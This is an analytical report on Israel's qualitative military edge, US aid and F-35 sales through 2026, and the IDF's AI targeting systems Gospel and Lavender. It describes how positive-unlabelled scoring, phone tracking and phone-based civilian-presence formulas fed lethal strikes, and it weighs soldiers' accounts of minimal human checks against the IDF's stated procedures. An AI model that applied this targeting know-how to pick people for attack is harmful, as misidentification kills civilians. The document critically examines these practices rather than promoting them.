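# Israel's qualitative military edge and the use of AI in place of soldiers

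## Why has Israel relied on quality against larger enemies?

Israel's qualitative military edge (QME) is its advantage over larger enemies in weapons, technology and skill. It is meant to make up for a shortage of mass, the military strength that comes from numbers of soldiers, units and weapons. Israeli governments have pursued this edge since the first years of the state, and American law has committed the United States to preserving it since 2008. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), a military of conscripts, career soldiers and reservists, have sought it through training, aircraft, guided weapons and drones, and since about 2020 through artificial intelligence.

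Israel had about 1.7 million people in 1953. Egypt alone had more than 20 million, and Israeli planners had to assume that Syria, Jordan and Iraq would fight beside it, as they had in 1948. Israel was also only about 15 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *Israeli Force Development*, an essay from about 2016, that Israel lacks strategic depth, meaning the room to absorb a heavy blow and then answer it, so its forces have to stop an invader at the border. That takes capable troops who are ready at once, but such a small population could not keep enough of them in uniform all year without wrecking the economy that paid for them.

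### A small regular army and a large reserve

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister and defence minister, addressed the problem in a broad review of the army that he presented to the cabinet on 18 October 1953, shortly before he retired to Sde Boker. Historians usually treat the review as a founding statement of Israeli security doctrine. *The situation of the army and the security needs*, an Israel Ministry of Defense archive page, summarises the review with an emphasis on the soldiers. Ben-Gurion wanted the army to teach them Jewish culture and love of the country, and to erase the divisions between communities. "A unified nation is a precondition for a fighting nation," he concluded. His demand was practical as well as patriotic, because a large share of the recruits were recent immigrants with little in common.

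This thinking produced an army with a small regular core and a large trained reserve. Conscripts serve full time for a few years, learn a military trade and then pass into the reserves, which the IDF calls up for war or periods of duty. Yigael Yadin, chief of staff from 1949 to 1952, liked to describe the Israeli civilian as a soldier on eleven months' leave. In peacetime, conscripts and career soldiers guard the borders and run the air force and intelligence services. In a major war, reservists collect their equipment from depots and bring most ground formations to full strength within a few days.

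Israel's early history suggests that quality was meant to multiply the effect of this near-universal mobilisation, not to replace it. In the 1950s Israel was poor and had no general lead in weapons that could have taken the place of soldiers. *The Elusive Presence of Technology in Israel's Strategic Security Thinking*, a 2022 article by Eviatar Matania, Oren Podhorzer and Nir Daniel for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, dates the country's military and technological superiority from the 1990s onward and traces it to decades of earlier investment in people. Similarly, Horowitz writes that Israel pioneered the use of precision munitions in the 1982 Lebanon War, but only really embraced technology as a way to extend its edge significantly from the mid-1990s. For its first four decades, then, the IDF's quality lay mostly in training, leadership and motivation, which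 are qualities of soldiers and cannot make up for having too few of them.

The October 1973 war shows how Israel combined quality with mass mobilisation. On the Golan Heights, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks initially faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. Well-trained crews in prepared positions held long enough, in places only just, for the reserves to arrive and counterattack.

In *Numbers Do Count* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 1981), the strategy scholar Michael Handel made a general argument against relying too heavily on quality. He argued that quality can offset numbers only within limits, and that a technological lead tends not to last because opponents buy or copy the technology that beat them. A state that has given up numbers for such a lead may end up with neither.

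In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality a smaller force needs to match a larger one. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, and its fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. An army outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective to draw. Where the ground lets only equal numbers meet, strength rises in proportion to numbers, and units three times as effective are enough. Minefields and an anti-tank ditch gave the Golan defenders some of this advantage by channelling the Syrian columns. Real battles follow neither formula closely, but the model gives reason to doubt that a modest edge in quality can make up for a large gap in numbers on open ground.

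### The edge in American law

American planners first applied the idea of a qualitative edge to Europe, where the Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO, and only later to Israel and its Arab opponents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). For decades, Israel customarily got American aircraft first (the F-15 in 1976, six years before Saudi Arabia), got a better version, or got the right to modify its own.

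Congress turned the habit into law in the Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008. The definition of QME in that act has several parts, and each of them matters:

- Israel must be able to "counter and defeat" any credible conventional threat, whether it comes from one state, a possible coalition of states or non-state actors. The coalition is Ben-Gurion's old problem. The non-state actors bring in groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas.
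- It must be able to do so with "minimal damage and casualties", so a victory at a heavy price would not meet the standard.
- The means are superior weapons together with command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, all of them technically better than the enemy's.
- Israel must have these means "possessed in sufficient quantity".

The last phrase bears directly on the dispute about numbers because it makes sufficient quantity part of the statute's definition of the qualitative edge. A handful of excellent aircraft would not satisfy that definition. American practice has followed the same logic. When the Obama administration sold F-15s to Saudi Arabia in 2010, it agreed to sell Israel 20 more F-35s, the most advanced American fighter available for export.

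The law mostly requires Washington to assess and explain. The administration must assess Israel's edge every four years. Before it exports defence articles to any other Middle Eastern country, it must determine that the sale will not adversely affect that edge. Since a 2014 amendment, it must also explain, for major equipment, how Israel could deal with the buyer's improved capabilities. These provisions set no level of aid and give Israel no veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that the determinations can be classified and that Congress may see only a stock sentence saying the sale will not alter the basic military balance in the region. The rule's effect therefore depends a good deal on how an administration interprets it.

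### Aid and arms sales in late 2026

The money comes from separate agreements that are not legally binding, and Congress has to fund them each year. The current agreement covers 2019 to 2028 and is worth $38 billion, with $33 billion for military equipment and $5 billion for missile defence. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 estimate put the equipment grants at about 14% of Israel's defence budget. That share is smaller than in earlier decades because the Israeli economy has grown.

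On 3 November 2026 President Donald Trump announced that US military aid payments to Israel would stop at the end of the year, under a deal he had made with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. He said Israel no longer needed the money, according to *Trump says US will stop $4 billion military aid to Israel* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor. Netanyahu wanted to end the aid, but over about a decade, Cook reported in *Donald Trump announces end to Israel payments as Americans head to polls* (2026).

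Within a week, the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported that the two governments were finalising a further agreement worth $16.5 billion over five years, with direct aid ending in 2033. i24NEWS's *US military aid to Israel set to be halved in 2028* (2026) relayed the report and described the plan as a halving. The total would halve, but so would the period, so the average would stay at $3.3 billion a year. American spending on joint air defence, now $500 million a year, would rise by an amount not yet settled. Trump's announcement had surprised the Israeli officials in charge of the talks, and as of 9 November neither government had announced a final deal.

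A sudden stop to American aid would be awkward because Israel buys weapons in instalments. For the F-35, a group of banks pays the manufacturer, and the United States repays the banks out of later years' aid. Without that aid, Israel would have to pay for existing contracts itself, borrow elsewhere or cancel them. The military relationship would still continue. Steve Simon argued in the Quincy Institute's *The Disappearing Aid Check* (2026) that phasing out the grants is not a step towards ending American military assistance.

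The arms sales may matter more for the edge itself. In September 2026 the State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion, subject to review by Congress. Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition there. Israel has 50 F-35s (i24NEWS, *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia*, 2026), and its defence establishment reportedly opposes the sale (Israel National News, *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF’s military edge*, 2026). A plan to sell F-35s to Turkey had emerged in July, also over Israeli objections. Eichner (2026), in *Trump’s Turkey gamble threatens Israel’s military edge*, saw this as a possible shift from decades of American policy.

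When the United Arab Emirates sought F-35s in 2020, Netanyahu's office said that he opposed the sale, while press reports claimed he had privately agreed not to block it. The Emirates already flew F-16s more advanced than Israel's, as an Israeli minister conceded at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (2020). So the edge has never required Israel to own the better model of every weapon. But if two air forces fly the same fighter in nearly equal numbers, the edge has to come from modifications, munitions, intelligence, or the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

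### Spending money to save soldiers

A military can spend on equipment and software so that it needs fewer people for the same task, which economists would call substituting capital for labour. This is different from using better equipment to beat an enemy. Horowitz starts from a political science finding that wealthy states tend to defend themselves with capital rather than labour, and he thinks Israel fits it well.

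Horowitz's main example is drones. A sophisticated drone still needs a large ground crew, so drones do not immediately reduce the number of people required. They first widen the pool of recruits, because somebody too short or too heavy for a fighter cockpit may have the reflexes and intelligence to fly a drone. This is a real gain in a small country. Later, automation allows fewer people to deliver the same striking power. On the Gaza border, Israel deployed the Guardium, an unmanned patrol vehicle that could run by remote control or partly on its own. Horowitz judged that such machines could greatly reduce the labour of guarding a frontier. The Guardium's manufacturer folded in early 2016, which he attributed to the market still being too small. At sea, unmanned boats patrol and hunt for mines.

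He also counts Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and cites a claimed success rate of 90% at one point in the 2014 Gaza conflict, though some analysts dispute that figure. Iron Dome fits the argument poorly because it protects civilians from rockets that no number of infantrymen could have shot down. It adds a capability rather than replacing soldiers, except to the extent that it spares the army a ground operation to reach the launchers.

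However, the IDF spends most of its time on counterterrorism, counterinsurgency and policing among Palestinians. Horowitz thinks skilled people remain essential for this work because it involves dealing with a local population and should rely less on lethal force. He suggests a mixed force that relies mainly on capital for conventional war and on labour for other work. He also points out that conscription makes Israeli soldiers cheaper than volunteers would be. This gives a defence ministry less reason to replace them with machines.

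Since the 1980s the IDF has halved its field divisions and reduced its tanks to about a third of their peak number, in line with thinking later called the "small and smart army". Better weapons surely made these cuts easier to accept, but the threat from enemy armies also shrank. Egypt had made peace in 1979, Iraq's old army disappeared after the American invasion of 2003, and civil war devastated Syria's. Horowitz wrote that Israel had never been safer from a conventional invasion. With fewer enemy tanks to face, the IDF could manage with fewer of its own regardless of its spending on electronics, so the cuts alone don't prove that technology replaced soldiers.

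### A goal without a route

If Israeli governments had meant to replace soldiers with technology, the plan would probably appear in their strategy papers. The most important of these is the national security doctrine that a committee under Dan Meridor, a former minister, proposed in 2006. Two of its nine core principles concern the qualitative edge. The fourth holds that Israel's power should rest mainly on its own national strength, which depends on keeping that edge. This is slightly at odds with the air force's use of American aircraft bought with American grants. The eighth holds that Israel should promote the edge by exploiting its relative advantages at the national level, through human capital, technological opportunities and organisational ability. The government never formally approved the report but adopted some of its recommendations in practice.

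Matania, Podhorzer and Daniel tested this document, the IDF's published strategy of 2018 and the national cyber security strategy of 2017 against a standard scheme in which a strategy must link its ends, the ways to reach them and the means required. All three documents treat the technological edge as an end, but the researchers found no comprehensive account of how to achieve it or what tools it would take. They apply this criticism fully to the first two documents and only partly to the cyber strategy, which the cyber directorate published while Matania headed it. American and British strategies, by comparison, dealt with technology comprehensively.

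This evidence has obvious limits, which the article in INSS's journal acknowledges. Published papers are a poor guide to what a secretive defence establishment does, the government adopted none of the three, and the article itself describes Israel as stronger in practice than in theory. Israel plainly built advanced weapons without a written plan for doing so. Deciding how many soldiers those weapons can free up is a different problem, because someone has to specify which tasks the equipment will take over and how large a reserve must remain in case it fails. A general commitment to staying ahead in technology doesn't answer either question.

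## What do Israeli planners and writers expect AI to do for a small army?

Israel's strategy papers did not specify which tasks technology should take over from soldiers. Officers and researchers who have written about artificial intelligence since about 2020 expect it to analyse intelligence, find and strike the enemy faster, and put unmanned vehicles where soldiers now go. Few promise a smaller army. Most expect the same people to achieve more, and some want AI for work that no number of people could do.

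Like precision weapons, AI appeals to a small state as a way to make up for a shortage of people. Liran Antebi, an Israeli researcher on military technology, argued in 2021 that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every part of the military and the economy. She thought Israel's small size could help, since its universities, start-ups and army units are close together and reservists carry knowledge between them. The government wants Israel to be among the world's top five countries in AI, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. But AI also needs skilled engineers, who are especially scarce, and private companies pay them better than the army does.

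### Analysing intelligence

The expected saving in people is clearest in intelligence. In *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), Y.S. noted that intelligence organisations employ thousands of linguists to listen to enemy conversations, read enemy documents and translate them. He forecast that machines could take over more than 80% of their tasks within five years. Y.S. is Yossi Sariel, a brigadier general who wrote the book during a year of study in Washington. The magazine +972 confirmed in its investigation *Lavender* (2024) that the author was the commander of Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit.

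Sariel's forecast is about tasks rather than whole jobs, and he said that the agencies would still need linguists in five years. If a machine does four-fifths of a linguist's work, a commander can cut the team to a fifth of its size, or keep everyone and cover five times as much material. But in the book, Sariel expected the jobs of linguists and aerial-image analysts almost to disappear by 2040. He thought that intelligence analysts were becoming more important, because somebody has to ask the right questions. In one example, an analyst looks for a person who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, was seen driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. The system needs phone, location and camera data in one place to answer that. People working through each kind of data separately would probably finish too late.

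Officers at the Unit 8200 centre that employs such linguists were more cautious. G., G. and L., in *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that they did not wish to replace their people, but their goals included gradually replacing "human functions of information retrieval". They wanted linguists to become language experts who train the machine and step in where it fails. Even a perfect transcript leaves out intonation and cultural references that can change the meaning of a conversation. Commercial translation software was not designed for the languages and situations the unit deals with, so soldiers spent thousands of hours labelling examples for it to learn from. The software therefore saves labour only after soldiers have done a lot of work, and some of that work must continue because the material keeps changing.

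David Siman-Tov, a lieutenant colonel in the reserves, wrote in The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* that translation software also lets analysts read Arabic or Persian material in Hebrew without waiting for a collection unit to process it. According to Daily Alert's digest of the article, Unit 8200's commander did not expect machines to replace people in intelligence decisions in the foreseeable future.

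### Finding and striking the enemy faster

Sariel's main military proposal was a "targets machine". He was thinking of Hezbollah, which he said had more than 100,000 rockets and hid launchers in Lebanese towns and villages. He imagined Israel entering a war with 80,000 targets and adding 1,500 more every day. The military would know whether fighters were present at each site and when it could strike without harming civilians.

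Sariel saw people as the bottleneck. Thousands of investigators would need years to prepare the first list of targets, and within weeks or months nobody could be sure which entries were still valid. Once fighting began, no number of investigators could find new targets fast enough. His "human bottleneck" also included the time officers take to approve each target.

He compared the machine to the Facebook software that suggests possible friends. Analysts collect data on the area and its population, including phone records, social media connections and pictures, and store it so that software can link the different kinds. They then build a model from features that tend to go with enemy activity. A few features may be strong and come from secret sources, while hundreds or thousands may be weak, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, changing phones every few months or moving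 house often. The team checks the model against known targets, adjusts the weight of each feature, and tests the result on data not used to build it. The model can then suggest new places where launchers may be hidden.

Sariel wrote that a match of 70% or 80% in testing is usually good enough. He did not define a match, but if it means the share of suggestions that are correct, 300 to 450 of each day's 1,500 new targets would be wrong, and somebody would have to catch them. Sariel insisted that people and machines would make these decisions together, since a machine has no ethics and cannot understand context. But officers would have to approve about one target a minute, day and night, which requires either many officers or very little time for each target. If software finds targets faster, approvals will be delayed further unless the checks speed up too.

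Sariel wanted the targets machine because hiring more investigators could not have produced the same result, not because it would save soldiers. He recognised that machine learning's need for thousands of past examples was a weakness, since each war is different and the enemy tries to mislead. His answer was to build the models from the accumulated data on the enemy, not from the features of earlier wars.

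Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff from 2019 to 2023, based the IDF's plans on similar hopes. RSIS says his Operational Concept for Victory and the Momentum multi-year plan, which began in 2020, express how Israel expects AI to change war. The plans relied on sensors to expose fighters and launchers hidden among civilians, and on networks to pass their location at once to whoever was best placed to fire. Destroying the enemy's forces quickly would then keep the war short. G. and colleagues described their centre's part in this as giving troops processed data within seconds, so that they would not have to wait for people to produce it.

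In the 2010s the air force built up the capacity to strike 3,000 targets a day so that it could quickly stop rocket fire from Hezbollah and Hamas (Heller and Dank 2025, *The Vanishing Enemy*). That rate helps to explain why Sariel wanted so many targets. At 3,000 strikes a day, a bank of 80,000 targets would run out in less than four weeks, or in less than eight with 1,500 new targets a day.

Sariel reasoned that an enemy whose situation gets worse every day will want to stop fighting. The length of a war also matters for manpower, because it determines how long reservists are away from their jobs and families. If the enemy does not give up, an army that planned for a few weeks needs more people to relieve the reservists it called up first. The war that began in October 2023 lasted two years.

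Eran Ortal, a brigadier general whose ideas influenced Momentum, doubted that long-range strikes could win wars. In 2019 he took command of the Dado Center, where the IDF studies strategy and operations. He and Major General Tamir Yadai argued that the IDF had relied on such strikes since 1993 to punish and deter its enemies, and that this approach had failed. They wanted modernised ground forces that could find and suppress rocket launchers themselves and win a war in Lebanon or Gaza while the air force concentrated on Iran. They thus expected technology to give ground troops more to do. They were still calling for this shift to ground forces in 2023.

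### Preparing for an enemy who adapts

These plans depend on Israel using AI better than its enemies do. In *AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise* (2020), Meir Finkel, who commanded the Dado Center before Ortal, warned that the IDF recognised the potential of AI for itself but paid relatively little attention to how its enemies might exploit it. A year later, Sariel considered this possibility in a scenario for 2035, in which Hezbollah uses AI to direct its rockets and has more than 1,000 AI drones. He pointed out that the best AI comes from private companies, so enemies can buy it. This is close to Handel's 1981 argument that technological leads tend not to last.

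Finkel's remedy was a flexible army, in which junior officers could challenge doctrine, units had overlapping capabilities, and exercises got commanders used to surprise. In wartime, a special centre would collect lessons from the fighting and send units solutions within 24 hours. He proposed adding surprises involving AI to exercises and looking for ways to deceive the enemy's AI systems. He also thought the army might begin a large war with a limited operation, to learn how the enemy fights before committing its main force.

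Finkel's advice to keep overlapping capabilities is hard to reconcile with a minimal army, although he made no forecast about troop numbers. Overlap means keeping some forces that the expected war would not require. He also assumed that Western armies would have to invent the last 30% of their doctrine in the field, and a commander with spare units has more options for doing so.

Heller and Dank, writing after the Gaza war, argue that for about two decades the IDF built its forces against particular enemies, with the 2020 plan concentrating on Hezbollah and Hamas. Israel has since greatly weakened both, as well as Iran, and the Assad regime in Syria has fallen. Future threats could range from raiders in light vehicles to the regular army of a neighbour after a revolution.

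Planners would prepare for generic missions, such as defending against ballistic missiles, halting an armoured assault or neutralising a tunnel network. They would first describe each mission in numbers, without naming an enemy. For missile defence, they would specify how many missiles arrive in an hour and in a year, from what distances, and what share Israel must stop. They would then choose a method and work out the equipment and forces it requires. They could compare the gaps that remain in each mission to decide where to spend more. Finally, they would check the plan against a few concrete scenarios, such as another campaign against Iran or a ground attack on the Golan Heights.

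Heller and Dank acknowledge that the method may show that Israel needs divisions capable of manoeuvre, but not whether it needs ten or twenty. Without an outside standard, the answer may depend on the budget, rivalry within the military or the technology available. The article does not discuss AI, but the danger of letting technology drive planning clearly applies to it. An army could buy robots because industry can build them, and only later work out which soldiers they replace.

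### Unmanned vehicles in place of soldiers

Guarding a border takes many soldiers for long periods, so it seems a good task to automate. Sariel's "smart border" starts with a small stretch of ground. The army gathers everything it knows about that stretch, including its history, its terrain and the faces that usually appear there. It adds cameras, drones and equipment that registers mobile phones, then links the data so software can detect unusual events. A group of additional analysts works with the system and improves it every day. Sariel presented this as a way to protect the border better and did not estimate how many guards it might save. Hamas broke through the heavily monitored Gaza border two years after the book came out.

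A more modest project on the Syrian border, described in 2023, uses software to recognise suspicious patterns and prioritise video for human observers. This may let each observer cover more ground, but the army still needs observers.

Some projects do aim to reduce the number of soldiers needed. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned manufacturer, has been developing an armoured vehicle called Carmel that two soldiers could operate, compared with four for Israel's Merkava tank. It had not entered service by 2023. In 2021 the IDF began setting up three automated logistics centres where robots would pick items from the shelves. An explicit goal was to reduce personnel substantially. A civilian contractor is to run the centres for 20 years, so part of the reduction will come from moving soldiers' work to civilians. Warehouses are also easier to automate than battlefields because nobody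 is trying to deceive or destroy the robots.

In another IAI project, Standoff In, armed unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles would go ahead of the troops, and soldiers would control them from a safe distance. This would reduce the risk to soldiers but not necessarily how many are needed. In 2022 the developers expected the first capabilities within three years, though some experts doubted that such machines could work well in densely populated areas.

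The plans of 2026 make these efforts more central to the IDF. A new branch is to deal with AI and unmanned systems, and Hoshen, the IDF's current multi-year plan for building its forces, calls for pairing manned and unmanned units. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, has supported such ideas since at least 2023, when, as director-general of the Defense Ministry, he announced an organisation for AI and robotics and spoke of swarms and independent combat systems. Amir Baram, the ministry's current director-general, has forecast that robots could lead all wars within ten years.

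Drones, missile defences and software for analysing intelligence are already in service. The pairing of units is still a plan, and Baram's statement is a prediction about the 2030s. Neither establishes how many soldiers Israel will need. A paired unit might have fewer infantrymen than an ordinary one, or as many plus operators and mechanics for the machines.

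## What did Gospel and Lavender do, and whose work did they replace?

Gospel and Lavender took over much of the search for targets that Israeli intelligence analysts used to do by hand. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. Lavender reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. People still had to check the suggestions and approve the strikes, so the labour saved depended on how thorough the checks were, which the IDF and some of its soldiers describe very differently. Most of these soldiers spoke anonymously, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

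### Filling the target bank by hand

The IDF keeps a target bank, a list of places and people that officers have approved as possible targets. Entries can be as exact as a particular tunnel or one floor of an apartment building. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, carried by the NZ Herald, describes how a target got onto the list before the software existed. Analysts collected intelligence such as intercepted calls and satellite images, and had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target to ensure that an attack would comply with international law. Analysts also had to keep the entries up to date. A commander later decided whether to strike.

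Creating targets took a lot of time. Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, a new "machine" produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) quotes him at length.

Taken literally, the new rate was 730 times the old one, but 50 targets a year can't have been normal. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, and finding that many at 50 a year would have taken a century. Kochavi may have been thinking of quiet years or of one kind of target. He was also comparing the old rate with a rate during war, when intelligence work speeds up anyway. The machine he described included many people, since he was talking about the Targets Administrative Division, which the IDF set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers.

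The army did run short of targets, though. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had none of military value left after three weeks of the 2014 war and ten days of the 2021 war. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the IDF struck 15,000 targets, or more than 400 a day. As its existing list of targets ran low, the army used Gospel to add more.

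### Gospel and physical objects

Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had built a single repository of military intelligence called "the pool". Gospel runs hundreds of predictive algorithms on this intelligence and produces the coordinates of possible tunnels, rocket launchers and other sites.

One of the algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former military leader told the Washington Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. This search is the clearest case of software replacing labour in the targeting process, because an image analyst would otherwise have compared the photographs.

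According to a Unit 8200 commander, the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets in the 2021 war. That was less than a third of the roughly 1,500 it struck, so analysts must have found the rest in other ways or before the war. By 2 November 2023, the IDF credited Gospel with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that more than 22,000 targets had been struck by mid-December. "Helping" could mean anything from finding a site to adding a detail to an existing file, so these totals don't show how much of the work Gospel did.

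Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members as targets. Such a home is a target only because of who lives there, so a person or a machine first has to identify the resident.

### Lavender and people

Unit 8200 developed Lavender in 2020. The system gives people scores, according to three people familiar with the systems who spoke to the Washington Post. Being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score, as could some of the clues Sariel had suggested in his book, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Officers reportedly choose the score above which the army treats someone as a possible target.

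Human Rights Watch has tried to work out Lavender's method from a presentation that Unit 8200's head of AI and data science gave in February 2023. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which searches a whole population for people who resemble known members of a group.

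An ordinary classifier for identifying militants learns from examples of known militants and known civilians. An intelligence agency has a list of known militants but no reliable list of civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, the agency labels the known militants as positive examples and leaves everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm finds characteristics that are more common among the known militants than in the rest of the population, then gives high scores to other people who share them. Some of those people will be unidentified militants, but others may be relatives or neighbours of militants, with the same contacts and habits.

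Even a small error rate means many people are wrongly marked when most of the population are civilians. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, where more than two million people live. If the software wrongly marked 1% of two million civilians, it would produce 20,000 false names. Officers could reduce that number by raising the threshold, but the tool would then miss more real members. Human Rights Watch concluded that the technique is not adequate for deciding whom an army may lawfully attack.

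Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home, so soldiers don't have to watch for each person. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but not how it works. The organization warned that a phone's location doesn't reliably show where its owner is, especially in a war, when people change devices and numbers.

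### The process according to the IDF

The IDF (2024) sets out its own account on a web page that it last updated on 19 October 2026. It rejects as "completely false" the claims that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously and that the army uses them in breach of international law. In its description, people make every decision:

1. Analysts gather, assess and categorise intelligence. The tools combine this existing material and do not create new intelligence.
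2. Gospel suggests objects that an analyst should look at. Lavender is a general-purpose database that links information about members of armed groups, and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.
3. The analyst independently examines the sources behind a suggestion, adds others where relevant, and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target. Neither tool may be the only basis for this decision.
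4. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
5. Other professionals contribute to an assessment of the operational, legal and humanitarian questions. A commander, who is not the officer who identified the target, then decides whether to strike.

The IDF adds that each strike needs its own estimate of military advantage and civilian harm, and that its procedures do not allow strikes on whole categories of target. It says the tools support analysts without replacing them, and make errors less likely. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan similarly describe the software as only a very preliminary step. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room".

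The IDF does not mention scores in this account, so Lavender could be both a database and a scoring tool. Like the IDF, Human Rights Watch does not class the tools as autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides whether to attack.

### The checks that soldiers described

Soldiers' accounts of the first weeks of the war are harder to reconcile with these rules. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and that many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. A check could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement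 was that the target was male.

In April 2024, +972 and Local Call, its Hebrew-language partner, had published a harsher account, *Lavender*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers who had all served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the early weeks officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers knew the system made what they regarded as errors in roughly 10% of cases.

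Nobody outside the military can check these interviews against its records. But the two investigations describe the same scoring and the same minimal check of the target's sex, and the Post had documents as well as interviews, so the accounts are hard to dismiss as one disgruntled officer's story. The IDF's statement describes what the regulations require, not how long analysts spent on each name in October 2023, so it doesn't rule the accounts out. Practice may have varied between units or improved later.

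Pressure to produce targets seems to have discouraged careful checks. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Officers interviewed by The Guardian said that before the war several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign off on it, but once the war began commanders shouted for more targets. One officer felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval and said, "It saved a lot of time" (Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*).

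Neither tool did the work of the second source or the legal adviser. Where soldiers saved time by skipping those checks, they could have done so without AI. Commanders higher up were also badly placed to make up for the missing checks. A former senior official told the Washington Post that intelligence reports did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's.

### The time needed to check 37,000 names

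The reported figures allow a rough estimate of the labour involved. The last column assumes that 300 people share the work equally.

| Time per check | Total for 37,000 names | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

At 20 seconds a name, the centre's whole staff could check the list in a morning. At five hours a name, each person would need about 51 shifts of 12 hours, and some of the early entries would be out of date by the end. Lavender saves the same amount of labour in both cases because it only produces the list. The number of names the army can use then depends on the people who check them. An army that insisted on five hours a name would need a large staff of analysts however fast the software was.

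If 10% of the marks were wrong, Lavender misidentified about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. A 20-second check that the target was male would not have revealed that Lavender had wrongly marked a man. A longer check might have, but it would have used up much of the time saved.

These are illustrations, not a reconstruction of what happened. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the error rate come from the +972 investigation. The longer times and the 300 soldiers come from the Post, whose range of times also covers checks on Gospel's suggestions. The number of marked people changed over time and reportedly peaked at 37,000. The army did not necessarily strike every marked person.

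### Speed, looser rules and civilian deaths

Critics argue that fast targeting and looser rules raised the number of civilian deaths. A security official who took part in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that in those operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. Software made it practical to list thousands of such people, and commanders also accepted more civilian deaths for each person targeted.

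Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, put it at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member in the recent war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought the lower threshold, the speed and the questionable accuracy had together raised the death toll.

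Software mainly affects the number of strikes, while commanders set the limit on civilian deaths in each. That limit may well have mattered more than Lavender's mistakes. With a 10% error rate, one strike in ten would be aimed at the wrong person, but a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would let the army kill civilians in the other nine too. Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 deaths by December 2024, more than half of them women and children. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, the IDF disputes its data, and it is impossible to tell from the total how many people would have died without the software.

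Automation also changed how soldiers estimated civilian harm. One soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula. Analysts estimated how many people were still in a district from the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

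If 10,000 people normally live in a district and phone data suggest that 2,000 remain, the result is 20% and the light is green, even if one of the buildings is still full. The formula also left out children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. The soldier thought that without AI the army might have phoned residents to ask whether they were at home, which would have been more accurate but much slower. The army still phoned people to warn them, and reported more than 25,000 live calls in the first weeks of the war.

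In reply to critics, the IDF says that better access to information makes targeting more accurate, and that the tools have, "if anything", minimised harm to civilians. This is possible in principle, since an analyst who sees all the relevant intelligence should make fewer mistakes than one who sees only part of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could have had this effect. But RUSI found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

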